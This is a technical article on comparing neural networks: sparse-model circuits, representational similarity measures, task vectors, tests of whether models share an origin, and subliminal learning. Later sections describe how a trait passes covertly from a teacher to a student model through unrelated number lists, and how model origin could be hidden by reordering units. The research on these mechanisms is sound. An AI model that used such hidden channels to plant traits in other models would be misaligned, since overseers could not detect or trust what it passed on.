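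The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer produces two signals. The "any mark" signal is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the "which mark" signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the "any mark" signal to find the opening mark and copies the "which mark" signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. Each weight in this circuit has a clear role because the signals at both ends have clear meanings. For example, the weight from the "which mark" signal to the attention head passes on the type of mark, and one can tell this without knowing the weight's exact size.

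Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. This happened in the full sparse model and also in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for an explanation than a circuit's small size.

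Sparsity also removes some of the freedom that makes weights hard to compare. Rotating the residual stream of an ordinary transformer can leave the model's function unchanged while altering every weight that reads from the stream. In a sparse model, the same rotation would destroy most of the zeros. For example, incoming weights of (2, 0) become (1.41, 1.41) after a 45-degree rotation. Requiring zeros therefore favours particular coordinates, although the hidden units can still be in any order. This does not establish whether separate training runs would arrive at the same circuits.

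Some circuits were less tidy. The units in the nesting circuit, for instance, had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. Some units still had several roles, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

The main limit is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the "which mark" signal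 in a sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

### Testing weights individually

Gao and colleagues explained selected circuits, but this does not show how many of a sparse model's weights have a describable role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on samples of non-zero weights. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote short programs meant to identify where the weight mattered.

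A good description has to include the places where the weight matters and leave out the places where it does not. To measure the former, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied and calculated how much of the damage this prevented:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight present only where the description f applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where the description applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. The researchers also kept the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if keeping it only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the rise, keeping it only elsewhere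 recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

They tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and an ordinary model by Jacob Drori (2026) with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. These are the percentages of sampled weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
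|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the most informative, because a description can pass once by luck. Its figures for sparse models are also lower than the 12 to 31% in the paper's abstract. The two Drori models make the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity. The sparse model had about six times as many describable weights as the ordinary one.

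In Gao and colleagues' model, one weight mattered almost only at the Python keywords "import" and "from". A unit that responded to numbers had nine non-zero incoming weights and, according to their descriptions, several were for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. Knowing only that the unit detects numbers would not have shown that its weights differed in this way.

The percentages depend on the method as well as the weights. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. The descriptions could refer only to nearby words and symbols, so a weight that mattered whenever a passage was about a person would have failed the test. The true share of weights with a describable role could therefore be higher.

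Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that their test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. Two weights could both matter only at "import" but have opposite effects, one making the model more likely to predict a certain next word and the other less likely. Their descriptions would be identical, so matching descriptions between two networks would not show that the weights had the same role.

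## Comparing activations instead of weights

Two networks can process the same input even if none of their weights correspond, and each produces a list of hidden activations. Like weights, these lists can't be compared number by number, because hidden units have no fixed order and the lists may differ in length. But one can give both networks the same set of inputs and compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network.

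### A dispute about sameness of meaning

The method comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind. In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that the meaning of a network's internal state is its position in activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. On this view, two states have the same meaning if they have the same position. In his early examples, each axis stood for a property, such as the strength of light in one band of wavelengths.

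Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions can be the same only if they are in the same space. To show that a state of one network means the same as a state of another, we would first have to show that the axes of the two spaces stand for the same properties. But this requires us to know already when two things have the same meaning, which the theory was supposed to explain. The spaces may also have different numbers of axes. For a = 3 and b = 1, the small network from the first section has the hidden activations (6, 1), while the version with its second unit split in two has (6, 1, 1). The same problem arises for brains, since two people can share a thought although no two brains are wired identically.

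In 1998 Churchland gave up the idea that the axes carry the meaning. As Townsend recounts, the revised theory held that a state's content depends on where it lies relative to the network's other states. Averaging the activations for all examples of a category gives a prototype, and lines between the prototypes form a shape. Two networks represent the categories alike if their shapes match, even if one shape is a rotated copy of the other. Churchland proposed a score for this:

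$$1-\text{average of }\frac{|d-d'|}{d+d'},$$

where d and d′ are the lengths of corresponding lines. The score has a flaw: if every line in one network is twice as long as in the other, the shapes are identical but the score is only 2/3. For evidence, Churchland relied on a different measure.

### Correlating distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied to Fodor and Lepore with a procedure that needs no interpretation of the axes. It has three steps:

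1. Give both networks the same m inputs and record the hidden activations.
2. In each network, calculate the Euclidean distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Three inputs, p = (3, 1), q = (−3, 1) and r = (1, 2), are enough to show the arithmetic. The table compares the small network with its split version and with a network whose two hidden units have the fan-ins (−1, 0) and (0, 2).

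| Network | Activations for p, q and r | Distance p to q | Distance p to r | Distance q to r | Correlation with the small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | (6, 1), (0, 1), (2, 2) | 6.00 | 4.12 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Split version | (6, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) | 6.00 | 4.24 | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| Other fan-ins | (0, 2), (3, 2), (0, 4) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.61 | −0.37 |

The weights of the small network and its split version cannot be paired one to one, but their distances agree almost perfectly. In the third network, q and r are the farthest apart instead of the closest together, and the correlation is negative. Three distances are far too few for a reliable correlation. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which give 196,251 distances per network.

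### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort reflectance spectra into five colours. They encoded the spectra in different ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. One encoding used 12 decimal numbers, another wrote the same measurements as 96 binary digits, and a third, the Gaussian encoding, represented each measurement as a bump of activation across five units. For each encoding, they trained five networks from different starting weights.

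Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 across the three encodings. The high correlation between the decimal and Gaussian networks is unsurprising, since the distances between their inputs already correlated at nearly 1. The binary encoding is a better test. Its input distances correlated with those of the other two at only about 0.6, so training had made these networks more similar than their inputs were.

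A fourth encoding contained only the three digits of each sample's number in the database. The samples were in order of colour, so the number still gave some information about the category. Networks trained on this encoding agreed somewhat less with the rest.

A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. For those with three to ten, trained on the full spectra of 61 numbers, the hidden distances of networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934. These distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.232, so the networks had not simply reproduced the arrangement of their inputs. O'Brien and Opie's colour networks followed this design, so they could have arranged the colours very similarly despite their unrelated weights.

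But learning the same five labels did not guarantee the same internal arrangement. Networks trained on the sample numbers agreed closely with one another, but correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on the spectra. Laakso and Cottrell think the shorter training in this experiment was the most likely cause of the low correlation. Townsend repeated the experiments, as described in Laakso and Cottrell's longer 2000 paper, and obtained similar results.

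### Which differences no longer matter

Several differences between networks have no effect on the correlation of distances:

- **Order of the hidden units.** A distance adds up squared differences over all the units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.
- **Rotation, reflection and shift.** Moving all the activation points together leaves the distances between them unchanged.
- **Uniform scale.** Doubling every activation doubles every distance, and correlation does not depend on such a factor.
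- **Layer size.** A distance is a single number, whether it comes from three units or three thousand.

The method therefore works even when the layers differ in size or have their hidden units in a different order, both of which are obstacles to comparing weights. Unlike matching individual units by their activations, it doesn't require any unit to have a counterpart in the other network.

However, the method does not account for every parameter symmetry. Rescaling the second unit of the small network by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the activations for p, q and r become (6, 10), (0, 10) and (2, 20). The distances are now 6.00, 10.77 and 10.20, and their correlation with the original distances is −0.80. Replacing the second unit with 100 copies, each with an outgoing weight of −0.03, gives the same distances and correlation. The method can therefore compare layers of any size, but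 duplicated units can distort the result.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because the units of a computer model have no given pairing with the channels of a brain recording. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a closely related method for comparing them. The relations between patterns can carry a lot of information. Townsend describes an experiment by Raizada and Connolly (2012), who used only the similarities among a person's brain responses, along with labelled responses from other people, to identify the stimulus category of each response. They got 44 of 48 right.

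### Centred kernel alignment

A later measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has become the de facto standard in machine learning, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the most common version, linear CKA, is

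$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The symbol ‖·‖_F means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up how strongly every unit in one network varies with every unit in the other, so the order of the units makes no difference. The table XXᵀ contains a similarity score for every pair of inputs, and linear CKA is also the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of scores. Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

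For the three inputs above, linear CKA between the small network and its split version is 0.999. It is 0.51 for the network with other fan-ins and 0.34 for the version with the second unit rescaled by 10. The rescaled network computes the same function as the small network but has the lowest score.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately accepted this sensitivity. A measure unaffected by both rotation and separate rescaling of each unit is also unaffected by every other invertible linear transformation. They proved that such a measure gives the same score for all layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, if their activation patterns are linearly independent. With three inputs and three units, an invertible matrix can turn any three independent patterns into any other three independent patterns. They also argued that scale matters in training, and found that networks trained from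 different starting weights have similar directions of greatest variation.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of units in two networks that correlate best, and its mean correlation identified the right layer only 1.4% of the time. The measures differed much less on transformers, where all of them passed the test.

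Some findings do not depend on the choice of measure. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) used a weighted version of CCA and found that wider networks ended up more alike. Kornblith and colleagues later found the same with CKA. Morcos and colleagues also trained some networks on correct labels and others on random labels, which can only be memorised. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than those trained on random labels were, although they still differed considerably.

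### What a high score can hide

Laakso and Cottrell's correlation uses all the activation points, while Churchland's theory concerns the arrangement of the prototypes. Townsend tested whether the two agree by training networks to recognise people in photographs. One collection, CAFE, has eight photographs each of ten people, and the other, Yale, has eleven each of 15 people. For each collection he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 smaller networks, five for every size from 5 to 25 units. The networks recognised 91 to 99% of the photographs held back from training. These are the average correlations between pairs of networks:

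| Distances compared | 80 units, CAFE | 80 units, Yale | 5 to 25 units, CAFE | 5 to 25 units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between the prototypes of different people | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of the same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | Below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look similar when all photographs are compared, but they show almost no similarity in which people they place near each other. Both results can be true because every successful network places photographs of the same person close together. Suppose that in each network, photographs of the same person are at distance 0, and distances between different people average 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and are unrelated to those in the other network. With ten people and eight photographs of each, the overall correlation between the two networks'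 distances is still about 0.80. Most of a high score can therefore come from both networks having learned the task.

It is less clear that the small size of the networks caused the disagreement. Every pair of 80-unit networks was also equal in size, whereas fewer than 4% of the pairs in the other group were. Comparing only networks of equal size would separate the effect of being small from the effect of being the same size.

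Comparing prototypes also avoids Garzón's 2003 objection that Laakso and Cottrell's method works only if both networks receive identical inputs, whereas people learn the same concepts from different examples. Prototypes require only shared categories, so one network's prototype for "red" can come from different samples than the other's.

The result also depends on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Suppose the small network gains a third hidden unit with the fan-in (−2, 0) and an outgoing weight of 5. This unit outputs zero whenever a is positive, so on such inputs the two networks' distances match perfectly and linear CKA is 1. But for a = −3 and b = 1, the original network outputs −3 and the enlarged network outputs 27.

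Two networks can have identical hidden activations on every input and still work differently. Changing the small network's outgoing weights from 1 and −3 to −1 and 3 reverses its output but leaves every hidden activation unchanged. Networks can also arrange inputs similarly for different reasons. If every banana in the test photographs is yellow and every plum is purple, a network that detects shape and one that detects colour will both separate the fruits. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from such similarities could explain contradictory findings in comparisons between image networks and primate vision.

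### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. An image model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that both models had in common. This measure, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, was higher for more capable language models, while CKA showed only a weak trend.

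In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why larger models can appear more similar than they are. One is width. For two networks with d units each and unrelated random activations on n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

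To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the highest score each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted the real score s to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29. After this correction, the correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

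In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours may not be very similar, so two models can agree because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, an image model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between models trained on the same kind of data remained stable. The rise in overlap as language ability improves also levelled off for recent models.

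The remaining overlap is still about 800 times the level expected from random neighbours, so chance cannot explain it. Koepke and colleagues interpret it as agreement on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. They also cite critics from 2025, including Tjandrasuwita and others, who found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty to details, such as whether a brown dog is chasing a red ball or a blue one.

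In October 2026 Shi, Han and colleagues disputed these criticisms in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider it unresolved whether models converge on overall distances.

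Shi and colleagues also point out that ten neighbours among millions cover a much smaller region than ten among 1,024, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap barely changes. This result is compatible with agreement on broad categories, but it does not restore the evidence for agreement on details.

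Language models can have similar activations even before training, apparently because they share the transformer design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Among the trained models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, similarity was highest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

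## When weights can be compared: models with a shared origin

The weights of independently trained networks cannot be compared directly because hidden units at the same position in two networks need not correspond. A shared starting point provides this correspondence. Developers usually adapt a large language model to a new purpose by fine-tuning it. They take a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights, and train it further on new data. Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint begin with identical weights, so each hidden unit in one has a known counterpart in the other.

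### Subtracting the starting weights

Suppose that the small network from the first section is the checkpoint, and two people fine-tune it on different data:

| Model | Weights | Change from the checkpoint | Output for a = 3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | (2, 0, 0, 1, 1, −3) | None | 3 |
| Model A | (2.2, 0, 0, 1, 1.1, −3) | (0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0) | 4.26 |
| Model B | (2, 0, 0.1, 1, 1, −2.8) | (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2) | 2.36 |
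| Model B, units swapped | (0.1, 1, 2, 0, −2.8, 1) | (−1.9, 1, 2, −1, −3.8, 4) | 2.36 |

The changes in models A and B are easy to read. Fine-tuning strengthened A's first hidden unit and altered B's second. Swapping B's hidden units afterwards does not change its function but makes the subtraction meaningless, as it is for an independently trained network. Fine-tuned models also inherit the scale of each unit and, in a transformer, the coordinates of the residual stream.

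Subtraction also removes the random starting values, which can hide the learned part of a weight in a wide network, and leaves the sum of the fine-tuning steps. The weights of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.999, which reflects what the models inherited. Only the cosine similarity of their changes, which is 0, compares what they learned in fine-tuning.

The difference between two sets of weights often has a simpler structure than the weights themselves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning, enforces this. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a change made of two thin matrices:

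$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change is a sum of at most r rank-one parts. The number r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-one change has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to have a favourite animal, then split the resulting weight changes into rank-one parts. For ranks below 64, the strongest part alone reproduced most of the preference. However, the strengths of the parts did not drop sharply after the first, so it would not have been possible to tell from the strengths alone that one part was enough.

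### Adding, removing and averaging changes

The difference between a fine-tuned model and its checkpoint is also called a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_0.$$

Researchers add task vectors to a checkpoint to give it several abilities, or subtract one to weaken an ability. For a = 3 and b = 1, adding A's change alone to the small network raises the output by 1.26, and adding B's alone lowers it by 0.64. Adding both raises it by 0.62, to 3.62. The combined effect is exactly the sum of the separate effects because the two changes affect different hidden units. If two models' changes affect the same unit, they can interfere.

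LoRA stores its change separately from the checkpoint, so the change is simple to add and remove, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Nief and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights, questions such as what its favourite animal is. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Adding one rank-32 change raised this to 50.4%.

Crisostomi explains why adding task vectors can work by relating them to gradients. If fine-tuning on task k consists of one gradient descent step on all the task's data, the task vector is −η∇Lₖ(θ₀), where η is the step size. Adding the vectors for several tasks gives

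$$\sum_k\tau_k=-\eta\,\nabla\Big(\sum_k L_k\Big)(\theta_0),$$

which is the step that training on all the tasks together would have taken. With more steps this is only an approximation, because each model calculates its later gradients at a different point in weight space. Crisostomi also argues that task vectors inherit a low-rank structure from gradients, and uses this structure to compress them and reduce interference.

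Merging by averaging is closely related. The average of two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint is

$$\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}=\theta_0+\frac{\tau_A+\tau_B}{2},$$

so it keeps the checkpoint at full strength and halves each change. An average of independently trained networks has no such common part, which is why researchers usually try to match the units first. For the small network, averaging A and B gives an output of 3.28, a little under halfway between the checkpoint's 3 and the 3.62 from adding both changes.

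Models can also be mixed in unequal proportions. An evolutionary search can choose the proportions by creating many mixtures, testing them and making variations of the best ones. Testing takes most of the computation. Crisostomi's method, MERGE³, estimates each mixture's score from a small selection of questions, using a statistical model from educational testing that separates a question's difficulty from the test-taker's ability. This reduces the computation needed for evaluation by up to 50 times while preserving the quality of the merged models.

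### Testing whether two models share an origin

Inherited weights can also reveal where a model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for this. The null hypothesis, the assumption a test can reject, is that two models' weights are statistically independent. This is true if the models began from separately drawn random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

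A distance between two models has no natural scale, but it can be compared with the distances obtained after randomly reordering one model's hidden units. Training is equally likely to produce any order of the units, so each reordered copy was as probable as the original. If the models are independent, the original should be no closer to the other model than the copies are. If it is closer than all of 99 copies, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would give a result this extreme 1% of the time.

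Smaller p-values would require many more copies, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster statistic. They pair the hidden units of two layers by the cosine similarity of their fan-ins and check whether paired units have the same position. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where h is the number of units in the layer and dᵢ is the difference between the positions in pair i. If four units match the units at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, r is 1. If they match those at positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0.

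For independent models, the best matches fall at random positions. In a layer of 10,000 units, r is then typically within about 0.01 of zero, so a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence of a shared origin. The same randomness that prevents direct comparison of weights therefore makes the test sensitive to even a weak tendency for matching units to share positions. The units of each layer can be reordered separately, which makes the layers' p-values independent, so the researchers can combine them.

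Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the design of Llama 7B, a language model from Meta. The models descend from six separately trained ones and form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The tests identified all 69. These are some of the p-values for comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

| Other model | Related to Llama 2 7B | Distance test with 99 copies | Unit positions |
|---|---|---|---|
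| Llama 7B, the earlier version | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Traces of a shared origin survive a great deal of training. Llemma, a mathematics model, had processed 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, over a third of the amount Llama 2 was trained on. Outputs are a less reliable guide to ancestry than weights. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's did, even though Code Llama descends from Llama 2 and Amber is unrelated. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

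To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different starting weights and data orders. After 18 billion tokens of training, the p-value from unit positions was 0.82, so similar training had not made the positions correspond.

### When someone has reordered the units

A person who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder its hidden units after fine-tuning. Unit matching would still find the right partners, but their positions would no longer agree. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a variant for gated feed-forward layers, which many language models use. Each hidden unit in such a layer has two fan-ins, and the layer multiplies the two results:

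$$D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\big).$$

G and U contain the two sets of fan-ins, σ is an activation function, ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication, and D contains the outgoing weights. Reordering the units without changing the function requires moving the rows of G and U together. The variant matches the units twice, once by the activations from G and once by those from U, and then correlates the two matchings. If someone reorders four units as 3, 1, 4, 2, both matchings recover that order, so their correlation is 1, even though the correlation between that order and the original positions is 0. For independent models, the two matchings should be unrelated.

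This variant has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair of Llama-7B models, the result was at most about 10⁻³⁰⁷.

A match is harder to interpret when someone has retrained part of a model. Zhu and colleagues replaced individual feed-forward layers of Vicuna with layers twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the originals. The test still linked the model to Llama 2. This makes the origin harder to conceal, but it also suggests that a layer can match because it closely imitates the original, even if it contains no copied weights.

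The variant also works for some models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, that is, by removing some of its layers and units. Zhu and colleagues tested every pair of layers and found which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably become the smaller model's 28. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining hidden units had counterparts spread across all 14,336 original positions. The two models' units partly correspond because one model was cut from the other. The tests cannot distinguish this from a case where both models descend from a common ancestor.

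### Subliminal learning

A shared origin can also affect what one model learns from another's outputs. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the usual experiment:

1. A language model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of random numbers. This model is the teacher.
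2. The researchers discard any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student limited to a rank-1 LoRA change named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely.

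Cloud and others gave an argument for why a shared start should matter. In a simplified form, the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produced the trait. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs change with each weight, for whatever inputs the training data contains. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, one gradient descent step changes the student's weights by

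$$s=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot s=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If Δ was a small gradient step towards the trait, then to a first approximation the student's step also moves towards the trait or has no effect on it.

A model with the output w₁a + w₂b for the input (a, b) shows how this happens. The teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and the teacher's w₁ then changes to 1.1. For the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 2.1 and the student 2. A training step of size 0.1 on this input moves the student's weights to (1.01, 1.01). The student's output for the input (1, 0), which was not used in training, rises from 1 to 1.01, towards the teacher's 1.1. Training on the input (0, 1) would have had no effect, because both models already output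 1 for it.

The guarantee does not apply to an independently trained student, whose outputs depend on its weights in a different way. The obstacle is that an accidental link between certain numbers and owls in one model need not exist in another. A different order of hidden units would not be an obstacle by itself. Training works the same way for any order, so a student that was only a reordered copy would learn a reordered version of the same change.

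The argument also doesn't cover a teacher that only receives an instruction, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. Blank and colleagues explain this case with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. They found that the instruction acts largely like such a vector and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the trait almost stopped transferring. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports this explanation. Its teachers received a steering vector directly, and part of that vector reappeared in the student's activations.

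In a further experiment, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The trait transferred more strongly, which points to accidental links in the weights.

### Transfer between different models

Early experiments found little or no transfer through numbers between models with different origins. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for it systematically, mostly with Pythia, a family of small language models. They compared students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

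| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

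The rise is in the probability that the student gives to the teacher's animal. Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of the runs above every control, so transfer does not require a shared origin, although it is usually far weaker without one. Shared starting weights were also less important in the OLMo family, where models that shared only their training data had a median rise of 3.4 points, compared with 2.1 for models that shared only their starting weights.

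Some of the signal may be simpler than the gradient argument suggests. Tang and colleagues generated new lists in which each number appeared as often as in a biased teacher's lists, but with no other pattern. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer within Pythia models and 5 to 36% within OLMo models.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because it peaked at middle ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change. Feng and colleagues found that the peak came from using one learning rate for every rank. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. Blank and colleagues claimed that the effect requires an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, but Feng's and Tang's groups both obtained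 it with plain gradient descent.

### Where a shared origin is not enough

Averaging can fail even for models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Image networks usually stay in one valley of the loss during fine-tuning, but in 2023 Jeevesh Juneja and others found that language models can end up in different ones. To test how this depends on the checkpoint, Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned slightly altered copies of BERT models saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million training steps. On two tasks that involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the most heavily trained checkpoint led to the highest loss barriers. Longer training also made some OLMo models less stable when the researchers fine-tuned them on mathematics problems.

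Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have adapted too closely to their original training data, but did not test this. A barrier can arise without any hidden units exchanging roles, so subtracting the checkpoint a model started from can still show where its weights changed, even if averaging the two models no longer works.

We cannot tell what a weight change does just from where it occurs. Its size can also be misleading, because rescaling a ReLU unit changes how much its weights must change to produce a given effect. Ranking changes by size could therefore give different results for two checkpoints that compute the same function.

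The effect of a weight change also depends on the input. After the weight change for wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it received its usual opening instruction, which begins "You are Qwen", but in only 12.9% when the instruction was empty. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues applied the corresponding weight changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen", and this recovered most of the preference. They had to run the model to discover this, since the training data contained only numbers and nothing in the list of changed weights refers to an animal.

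## What the problem means for interpretability

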